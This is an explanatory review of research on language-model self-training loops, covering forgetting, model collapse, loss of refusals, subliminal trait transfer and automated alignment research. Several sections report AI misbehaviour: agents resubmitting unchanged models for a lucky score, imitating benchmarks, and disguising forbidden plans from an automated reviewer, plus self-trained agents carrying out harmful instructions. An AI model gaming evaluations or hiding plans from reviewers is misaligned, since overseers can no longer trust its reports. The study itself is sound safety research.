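### RL's Razor

Training a model on a new task often damages its unrelated abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or calling software tools. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate correct answers from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

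More training usually brings both more learning and more forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared reinforcement learning with supervised training at equal performance on the new task. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and programming. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and hardly changed the benchmark scores. Supervised training lowered those scores a lot, especially when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp decline. Supervised runs on larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off.

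To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller experiment that they could run about 500 times per method. They first trained a three-layer network to label pictures of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. For the second task the network answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even picture, so it could solve the task equally well in many ways. They then trained it further on only the digits and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

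The table gives $R^2$ for several measures of change, which is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

| Measure of change during training | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, base model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
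| Change in the network's weights | 0.34–0.58 |

In the language-model runs, KL divergence with the base model as the first argument gave an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy. Measuring this divergence requires only the new task's data, so a developer can monitor it without testing every ability the model might lose.

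The training method seems to matter mainly because it affects how far the model ends up from the base model. In the small experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which fully correct labels were closest to the base model's own predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers written by a reinforcement-learned model gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning.

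### Why sampling from oneself keeps changes small

Suppose a base model gives 12% probability to a correct solution by algebra, 6% to one by trial and error, 0.01% to one in the formal style of a textbook, and the rest to wrong answers. If supervised training teaches it to give the textbook solution every time, the trained model is $\log(1/0.0001)\approx9.2$ nats from the base model. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, which almost never include the textbook solution, so it raises the probabilities of algebra and trial and error instead. These settle near 67% and 33%, which puts the trained model about 1.7 nats from the base model. Both trained models always answer correctly, but supervised training has also changed how the model writes.

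Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes from fresh samples or from reinforcement learning making wrong answers less likely. They tried a method that samples from the current model at every step but trains only on the correct answers, which is STaR's filter applied continuously. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that trained on both right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning, so the benefit seems to come from fresh samples.

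They also prove that, for a fixed reward of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the fully successful model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The best solution is the same filtered distribution as in the analysis of STaR. The proof assumes that the models reachable by training form a mathematically convenient family, which is generally not true of neural networks. It also puts the trained model first in the KL formula, whereas the measure that best predicted forgetting puts the base model first. The theorem fits the experiments well, but neither establishes the other.

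In all of these experiments the reward came from outside the model, as a known answer, a matching tool call or a completed task, so applying the results to loops in which a model judges itself is an inference. The link between distance and forgetting might well carry over, because it concerns the model's outputs and not the source of the reward. The tendency to stay close to the base model is less likely to, because a fixed check puts no pressure on the model to change once its answers are right, while a live judge or a vote changes along with the model. In the vote-trained run whose KL divergence jumped, the model ended up answering "1" to everything, although many solutions closer to the base model would also have earned the full reward.

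### Replications and rival explanations

Other groups have confirmed that reinforcement learning forgets less, but they disagree about whether KL divergence is the reason. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, general knowledge or the Countdown number puzzle. They measured average accuracy on the other two tasks, on competition mathematics and on two safety tests. The supervised runs used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the two larger models.

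| Model and task | Supervised: gain on task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
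| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The difference also shows in open-ended conversation. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-4's answers on 41.6% of AlpacaEval prompts. It won none after supervised training on Countdown and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on Countdown. The supervised model probably won none because it answered ordinary requests in the style of the puzzle.

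Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for the Llama models on the instruction task. That fits Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, since their runs had no penalty either. The direct test of KL divergence fit their explanation less well. Across the runs on the two smaller models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, and higher divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. One Qwen run had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points outside its training task, while another had a divergence of 34.9 and lost 0.9. These figures are rough because the runs used different tasks, whose answers may differ in length, and each estimate came from 100 examples. KL divergence may still be a useful warning sign within one task, but a single threshold is unlikely to work everywhere.

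Chen and colleagues found that a model forgot heavily when it wrote five answers to each question once, before training, and then trained on the correct ones. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when it imitated a larger model. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it reached similar accuracy on the trained task with little or no forgetting.

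This may happen because five samples don't represent the full distribution of the model's own correct answers, which is the closest target to the model that is always correct. Training repeatedly on the same few texts pushes the model to reproduce their exact wording, which is a much larger change than becoming correct. With fresh samples, the target follows the model's current wording. If this explanation is right, drift depends on how often a loop samples as well as whose answers it uses. STaR and ReST-EM sample once per round and then fine-tune, so a single round can damage other abilities, even though both methods return to the base model before the next one.

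In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions with either reinforcement learning or supervised learning. They then identified which attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, contributed to the model's answers. In the base model, 297 heads did, about half of the total. The reinforcement learning model kept 68% of these, and the supervised model kept 52%. The reinforcement learning model also retained more of its earlier abilities, although its KL divergence from the base model was larger than the supervised model's.

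That result seems to contradict the KL explanation, but the comparison is not clean. Rojas Nunez and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model that had already gone through supervised training, and they measured divergence on the old tasks, not the new one. The overlaps are also less striking than they look, because some overlap would occur by chance. The supervised model used 265 heads, 46% of the total, so a random choice of that many would include about 46% of the base model's heads, and a random choice of the other model's 296 would include about 51%. The overlap is 6 points above chance in one case and 17 in the other, and the study covered only one small model. The results are a reason to look beyond output probabilities when measuring drift, but they don't yet offer a better predictor.

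### Whether training adds abilities

Staying close to the base model preserves its abilities, but it might also prevent the model from gaining new ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and concluded that current methods do not produce fundamentally new reasoning patterns, and that the trained models remain within the limits of their base models. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that training often raised pass@1 but left pass@k at large $k$ unchanged, and sometimes lowered it, so most of the gain was sharpening, meaning that the model became more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

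The same mechanism limited STaR, which could not learn from questions it always failed. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration, or tasks that let a model interact with an environment over several turns, might overcome this limit.

In *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They report that the trained model beat its base model across a wide range of $k$, the number of attempts allowed per problem, and solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Their method includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, but they periodically replace that reference with the current model.

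The two results are easier to reconcile once we measure how far "beyond the base model" is. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the base model can in principle produce any correct solution. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, a model that always solves it must be at least $\log(10^6)\approx13.8$ nats away. Over a 2,000-token solution, that minimum is only about 0.007 nats per token, so distance is not much of an obstacle to new abilities. Finding a first correct answer is harder, since 64 samples would include one only about 0.006% of the time.

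Training on other problems can remove that obstacle, as practice on shorter sums did for longer ones in STaR's arithmetic runs. Long training on many kinds of problems gives this more chances to happen, and a curriculum relies on it directly by moving from easier problems to harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* proposes a sensible test, which counts an ability as new if previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of samples. The paper claims that a curriculum can produce new abilities by this test.

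Some apparent expansion may come from learning the output format. If a puzzle requires an unusual format that the base model never produces, the base model fails every attempt, even when it could otherwise solve the puzzle. Learning the format then looks like a new ability at any $k$. Song and colleagues found that formatting inflated their first-round gains, and the same could happen with puzzles. Random successes can also look like expansion. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a frozen model appeared to solve new problems without any training.

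The debate concerns rewards from outside the model. A model that judges its own outputs has more trouble learning to solve new problems, because it must also pick out the first correct answer among wrong ones that it may score higher. In Qi and colleagues' self-judged runs, pass@32 (the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts) hardly changed over three rounds.

### Gains that reverse

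Repeated self-training can also make a model worse in some respects. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) tested iterative training on several kinds of problem, using measures other than pass@1. The models scored higher on benchmarks, but their answers became less varied and they did worse on problems unlike those in training, a pattern Wu and colleagues call self-improvement reversal.

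A model can lose variety without losing ability. For example, a model that used to give three wrong answers and one right one becomes less varied when it learns to give only the right one. Doing worse on unfamiliar problems is more concerning, because people usually train on a narrow set of problems expecting the benefit to spread to others. Together, the two findings suggest that the loop taught the models something specific to the training problems and somewhat weakened their more general skills.

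*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports a sharper reversal in a loop whose verifier could not make the same mistakes as the model. Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct wrote solutions to programming problems, and an automatic grader checked them. Training used REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method without GRPO's comparison between answers. The pass rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. These figures come from a single run.

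Lin also tried KL penalties in runs of three successive 50-step stretches. Every stretch peaked at 94% or higher, and the table shows where each one ended.

| KL penalty | End of stretch 1 | End of stretch 2 | End of stretch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 75% | 22% |
| 0.05 throughout | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| 0.01, then 0.02, then 0.03 | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Lin concludes that the penalties were harmful because each new stretch anchored the model to the damaged version left by the previous one. This would be a bad case of a moving reference, but it cannot explain the first stretch, when no damaged version existed yet and the penalised runs still ended at 7% and 0%. Lin does not report how many seeds these runs used.

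Unlike the vote-trained models, this one earned less reward as it collapsed, and a KL penalty would only have lowered its score further. Lin attributes the collapse to over-optimisation, in which training narrows the model to brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. Unstable updates would be an equally natural explanation, since REINFORCE without a baseline has noisy gradients and the model left by one bad update generates the data for the next.

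Part of the collapse may also be measurement noise. The run without a penalty finished its first stretch at 6% and began the second at 63%, although Lin says the second started from the checkpoint the first had left, with no training in between. In another test, Lin restarted training from the checkpoint at the peak and from one taken after the collapse. After 20 more steps, the run from the peak was at 81% and the run from the collapsed checkpoint was at 0%, which Lin presents as a dramatic difference. But their average pass rates over those 20 steps were 27% and 24%. Readings that change this much from step to step probably depend heavily on which problems are in the batch.

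Lin's experiments with several seeds show a milder pattern. In chains of ten 20-step stretches, run with five seeds, the 7B model's pass rate fell by an average of 17.6 points between the peak of a stretch and its end. GRPO reduced the drop only slightly, to 16.5 points. Some drop would appear even in a model that never changed, because the highest of 20 noisy measurements is nearly always above the last one. If the true pass rate stayed at 25% and each measurement came from 32 independent samples, the average drop would be about 14 points.

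After the ten stretches, REINFORCE ended at 11.8% and GRPO at 20.7%. Stopping each stretch soon after the step at which the previous one had peaked gave 22.2%, with three seeds. The untrained model scored 25%, so none of these chains seems to have improved on it. This is uncertain, because the models that trained for five stretches averaged 12.3% on one held-out set of Python problems and 41.5% on another. Lin also ran a short test on Gemma 3 4B, also with one seed, in which the score rose from 0% to 32.8% and fell back to 0%.

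The evidence therefore supports only the claim that a true verifier doesn't guarantee steady improvement and that a run can lose its gains. The evidence is much weaker for a sudden drop from 81% to zero, or for KL penalties making things worse. Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 7B with REINFORCE, for two passes through each of their datasets. Their models gained 5.7 to 11.9 points on the three tasks and lost at most 2.9 points elsewhere, so the method doesn't always lead to collapse.

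### Training on output that nobody selected

"Model collapse" usually refers to a different process, in which a model trains on generated text that nobody has scored or filtered. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text generated by its previous version. The text became worse with each generation, losing rare material first.

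Chance alone can make a model lose answers that the base model gave. Suppose the base model answers a question with A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and each round trains a new model to match the exact proportions in 100 answers sampled from the previous one. The first sample has a 37% chance of containing no B, and once B is missing it cannot return. The sampling favours neither answer, but on average the chance that two sampled answers differ falls by 1% per round, to 37% of its original value after 100 rounds.

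*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, argues that this result depends on discarding the old data. In practice, generated text accumulates alongside existing human text. In their experiments, keeping the real data and adding each new generation to it prevented collapse.

The same example shows why. If every round adds 100 answers to a growing pool, the samples from round $t$ make up only $1/(t+1)$ of it. The random error they introduce has a variance that shrinks with the square of that share. Relative to the error in the original 100 real answers, the total is at most

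$$1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\tfrac1{16}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64,$$

however many rounds follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a bound of this form for linear regression. If each round replaces the previous data, every term in the sum is about 1 and the error keeps growing.

Self-improvement loops differ from both cases because they select what the model trains on. Selection moves an answer's probability in a consistent direction instead of letting it wander at random, so small advantages compound, as they did for the convincing wrong answers that a judge accepted more often than correct ones. Drawing more samples averages out most random error, but it doesn't reduce a consistent preference.

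A reliable verifier changes the direction of the drift by keeping wrong answers from accumulating, as they can in unfiltered training. But it doesn't preserve the variety of correct answers. If a model uses an unusual method in 5% of its correct solutions to a question, and the loop keeps 10 correct solutions at random, as ReST-EM does, the method is left out about 60% of the time. It may still survive because solutions to other questions use it.

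Keeping real data in the mixture therefore helps less when a judge also selects which outputs to train on. The bound above assumes that each generation's errors are random, but a judge's preferences are systematic. The real data also shrink as a share of the growing pool, to 10% after nine rounds that each add as much generated data as there is real data. Holding the share fixed gives firmer protection. If a fifth of the training data in every round is human text, an answer that people give 10% of the time makes up at least 2% of the data, whatever the judge prefers.

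Many training loops, especially those that use reinforcement learning, have no stored pool of data to mix new outputs into. The closest equivalents are alternating reinforcement learning updates with supervised updates on human text, as in Lewis and colleagues' bargaining experiments, or adding a KL penalty against a fixed base model. STaR and ReST-EM restart from the base model each round, which discards the changes from earlier fine-tuning, but the new training data still contains the preferences introduced by earlier selection.

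## Whether human standards and character survive the loop

A self-improvement loop can erode a model's standards as well as its abilities. These standards include refusing harmful requests, admitting uncertainty, and judging what makes a good letter. They came from people, either directly or through text people wrote, but most loops use little of that material once training has begun.

### Where a self-judge's standard comes from

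A model that grades its own answers learns what to reward from three sources. It learns what words such as "honest" and "relevant" mean from pretraining on human text. It learns which of two decent replies people tend to favour from preference data, in which people ranked answers. Written principles, like the constitution that Bai and colleagues used, specify what to look for in a particular answer.

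| Source | Where it enters | Role after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Pretraining | None, unless the loop restarts from the base model, penalises distance from it or mixes in human text |
| Human preference data | Training the judge | None, unless the judge stays frozen or trains on the data again |
| Written principles | The grading prompt | Part of every grade |

Once the model in Yuan and colleagues' loop began judging its own outputs, human rankings had no direct role, so the rubric was the only human standard used directly in each round's grading.

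A judge's grading can change even when its rubric does not, because the judge has to decide what counts as "expert" or "free of padding", and training changes the weights it uses to decide. The Meta-Rewarding judge, for example, became more lenient under the same rubric. Freezing the judge prevents this but preserves its original mistakes. Known answers can also keep a judge accurate, as they did on GSM8K when the judge saw them for only 1% of the problems, but there are no answer keys for tact or candour.

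Chen and colleagues survey 1,250 papers and rank the signals a loop can learn from, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that loops have improved models most when they use high-ranking signals. They describe loops that also rewrite their own criteria as "divergent in principle" because no fixed standard constrains them. They acknowledge that they take each loop's criterion as given and that their classification cannot show whether it is still the right one.

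### Refusals before and after self-training

Refusals are easier to test than most standards, because researchers can send the same harmful requests to a model before and after training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this with several self-trained systems in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Their main test of training that updates a model's weights used the released models from Absolute Zero, the self-play loop scored by a Python interpreter. The table gives the share of safe answers on three sets of harmful requests, and the share of refusals on RedCode-Gen, which asks for malicious software.

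| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not run |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not run |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

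All 14 scores fell. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, so sampling noise cannot explain drops of 6 to 9 points there. HarmBench has only 400, and the 7B model's decline on it is 18 requests. Shao and colleagues also trained two 7B models themselves for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps, and safety declined gradually.

The reward had nothing to do with refusing, so nothing in training maintained the habit. A lenient judge cannot have caused the loss of refusals, because the interpreter that served as judge doesn't change. These were also pretrained models without the safety training that chat models receive, so they had probably learned the refusals they lost from text.

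Part of the measured decline in safety may reflect greater ability. On HEx-PHI, an answer counts as unsafe only if it gets the worst of five grades, for directly fulfilling the harmful request. A model that becomes better at following instructions can therefore look less safe even if it is no more willing to comply than before. Greater ability doesn't explain the decline on RedCode-Gen, where a clumsy or irrelevant program does not count as a refusal. On that test, the 7B Coder model went from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one. It may have learned to answer any request with code because training had rewarded only code.

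The decline was not limited to pretrained models. Shao and colleagues also found one in a 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama model trained with AgentGen, a method that generates its own environments and planning tasks, and another in SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks that a generator matches to its current ability. On 140 test tasks, the share that SEAgent ended with an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. The trained agent carried out harmful instructions of a kind the original had refused and clicked on phishing sites the original had avoided. Each of the ten scenarios had only about 14 tasks, so their individual results are noisy, and one scenario improved.

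Shao and colleagues then gave the 7B Absolute Zero model a short round of safety training. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-training. They conclude that the repair was only partial, but the remaining gap is five requests out of 400, too small to distinguish from a full recovery. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a repair in a related setting, where a model lost its safety behavior after ordinary training on reasoning problems. Mixing as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning into the training data kept harmful compliance low without reducing reasoning ability, though about 37% of the safe answers still contained attempts to justify complying.

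Shao and colleagues also tested agents that improve without any change to their weights. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B stored lessons from past programming tasks and read them before new ones. It refused 99.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests without these notes and 54.4% with them. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references raised the rate to 66.9%. In another test, agents that created and reused their own software tools behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Since the notes lowered refusals by 45 points without changing the weights, a drop in refusals after training does not establish that the model has lost the ability to refuse.

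Xu and colleagues also checked refusals over their three self-training rounds. Refusals appeared to fall by 10 points in a probe with 10 mildly harmful prompts, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repetitions of the larger probe gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and they conclude only that any change is smaller than about 11 points. Nearly all of the declines that Shao and colleagues measured on HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench would fit within that limit, so the two studies do not conflict.

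Neither study tracked honesty or sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever a user believes. Related evidence comes from consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar responses to different versions of a prompt. Africa and Mani argue in a 2026 paper that this training can entrench misaligned tendencies a model already has. Similarly, agreement rewards make a model more certain of a wrong answer if that answer was already its most common one.

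### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, the training data plausibly taught the new behaviour, for example by rewarding only code. Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect in 2025, which they call subliminal learning. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student model on these sequences, which never mention cats. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

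Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another group reproduced it in Gemma 3 4B.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a smaller version that uses a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network also has "ghost outputs", which share its internal layers but have no task. Training the teacher on digits changes its ghost outputs as a side effect. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise. It acquires some of the teacher's ability to classify digits without seeing a digit or a label.

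Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this effect. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and let the teacher's training change them by a small amount $\delta$. Let $J(x)$ be the table of derivatives that gives how much each output on input $x$ changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\,\delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

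$$\delta_S=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\,\delta,$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\delta\cdot\delta_S=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|J(x)\,\delta\|^2\;\ge\;0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are. It points partly in the same direction whenever the change in the teacher's weights affects the teacher's outputs on those inputs.

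Suppose a network has two weights. The first sets how much it prefers cats, and its output on number prompts is 0.6 times the first weight plus 0.8 times the second. The teacher's training raises the first weight by 1, so its number output rises by 0.6. A student with the same starting weights can match that output in one step by raising the first weight by 0.36 and the second by 0.48. The student then gains 36% of the teacher's added preference for cats without seeing a question about animals. In a network that started from different weights, a higher number output might go with a weaker preference for cats, so matching the teacher's output would weaken the student's preference.

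The theorem requires the student to start at, or very near, the teacher's starting weights, and it covers a single gradient step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem doesn't guarantee later steps will stay aligned with the teacher's change, particularly once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) finds that the alignment lasts over many steps in the digit experiment, but that experiment uses a far simpler network than a language model.

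The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which can be too small to notice in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights did not pass on the trait in any of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The trait did appear with LoRA and an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, fitted the number sequences about as well without passing on the trait. Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the teacher's responses also destroys the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

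### Subliminal learning inside a loop

Self-training loops easily meet the condition of shared starting weights, but the effect depends on which weights each round starts from. In a loop that continues from the latest model, as SPIN does, the teacher and student are the same network when a round begins, so the student already has any trait the teacher could pass on. Without selection, a model's average update from training on its own samples is zero.

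The theorem matters more for STaR and ReST-EM, which return to the base model each round. The student starts from $M_0$ and trains on text from $M_{t-1}$, a fine-tuned version of $M_0$. This is close to the theorem's setup, with the previous round's model as the teacher. Restarting discards the old weight changes, but training on the generated answers might bring some of them back, including traits that aren't visible in the text. Zelikman and colleagues did see STaR's style drift despite the restarts, though training on text that visibly has a style is enough to explain that.

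None of these experiments passed a trait through a self-training loop, so extending their results from one teacher and one student to many rounds is an inference. The two-weight example illustrates what might happen. Suppose selection adds 1 unit of an unwanted trait each round, and a restarted student recovers 36% of what its teacher had. The trait is 1 unit after the first round, 1.36 after the second and 1.49 after the third, and it levels off at about 1.56. In a loop that keeps its weights, the trait would grow by 1 unit every round. Restarting would therefore limit this kind of drift without removing it. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* adds that a student may recover a smaller fraction from a teacher that has moved further, which would lower the limit.

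These results also suggest first testing loops like the one Xu and colleagues ran, because its self-training rounds used LoRA, the condition under which the open models passed on traits.

### A loop that improved behaviour

Training on a model's own outputs can also improve its behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe work at Anthropic in which AI agents developed training methods to correct ten faults in small open models. People chose the faults, which included sycophancy, deception, bias and reward hacking. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault.

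The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Five worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result without showing the agent any test questions. For each benchmark, the program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 40%, 30% and 20% of three gaps scored 29%, but one that closed 60%, 50% and 0% scored zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly reduced scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

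For all ten faults, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Optimising against a single benchmark did not generalise this way.

The rules forbade the agents from using a stronger model's answers, and 74% of the 1,601 methods drew on text that the target model had written itself. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods had the model write answers that didn't give in to the user and trained it on them. These models thus learned largely from their own words, as the models in Absolute Zero did, but here people had made good behaviour part of the score. The score came from outside in both cases, so the result does not show that a model can maintain its standards by judging itself.

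Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Ten created training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. Some attempts did more than one of these things. No cheating attempt became the reported method for any fault. The count is probably a minimum, because Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case and may share blind spots with agents that ran on the same model. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

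In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, roughly 2,400 examples had brought the early version's score on a simulated audit of the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers addressed all ten faults together because fixing one can make another worse.

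The method works only for faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains last through extensive later training on other tasks, and a method might damage abilities that nobody measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on harder questions could look successful while containing systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss. The ten faults avoid much of this problem because each has a benchmark, but the problem would remain for a self-judged loop that drifts in an unfamiliar way.

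### Selection or replacement

These results do not show whether self-training selects among characters that the base model learned from human text, or whether repeated optimisation gradually replaces those characters with behaviour that no person would show.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out the first reading. They argue that pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. Training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. As a formula, if $P(c)$ is the weight the model gives to character $c$, then after training on answer $y$ to prompt $x$,

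$$P(c\,|\,x,y)\;\propto\;P(c)\,P(y\,|\,x,c).$$

Suppose a model gives 90% weight to a candid adviser and 10% to a flatterer. The adviser would write a certain flattering reply 10% of the time, and the flatterer 60% of the time. Training on one such reply raises the flatterer's weight to 40%, and two more raise it to 80% and then 96%. Real training moves in much smaller steps, but the direction would be the same.

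The account explains some otherwise surprising results. Models trained to write insecure code for ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people, as though the training had selected a malicious character. Models trained on prompts that explicitly asked for insecure code did not show this wider change, since following that instruction is not a sign of malice. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that models keep using many of the same internal features after later training, which suggests that the Assistant draws on existing characters and was not learned from scratch. They are unsure how complete the account is.

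If the selection reading is right, a model in a self-judged loop should drift towards a recognisable kind of person, and the drift should spread to related traits. For example, if the judge rewards solutions that assert their own correctness, the model should start to bluff on other subjects too. A live judge might speed this up, because a model that flatters more may also give flattery higher grades. The change should be fairly easy to reverse, since the earlier character is still available. Under the replacement reading, the model should develop behaviour with no human counterpart, and repairing it should take more data the longer the loop has run.

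The lost refusals could fit either reading, since a programmer who writes whatever the client asks for is a familiar character. The repairs favour selection, because a short round of safety training recovered 13 of the 18 HarmBench answers that the Absolute Zero model had lost, and in the other setting 50 examples were enough. The memory experiment also fits selection, because the agent complied more often even though the weights that had produced its refusals stayed the same. However, none of these tests followed a model trained for many rounds on its own judgments.

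The collapsed runs look more like replacement, because no human character answers every question with 1. Xu and colleagues report a similar case, in which they trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on its own majority votes. In all three runs the model fell into endless repetition. The failure did not show in the accuracy of the votes during one run, which rose from 77.9% to 85.1% while the share of test answers that ran past the length limit went from 47% to 96%.

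Subliminal learning fits neither reading well. The student acquires a recognisable trait, a fondness for cats, from lists of numbers that give a reader no reason to think their author likes cats. Paraphrasing also destroys the signal, though it should leave evidence about character mostly intact. So the selection account may describe where a model ends up but not every way it gets there.

A small KL divergence from the base model can accompany a large change in behaviour, so distance alone does not show whether human standards and character survive. A more direct test would be to save a self-judged model after every few rounds and measure how many examples of the original behaviour each saved version needs to recover it. A constant number would suggest that training selects among the model's existing behaviours, and a rising number would suggest that it replaces them.
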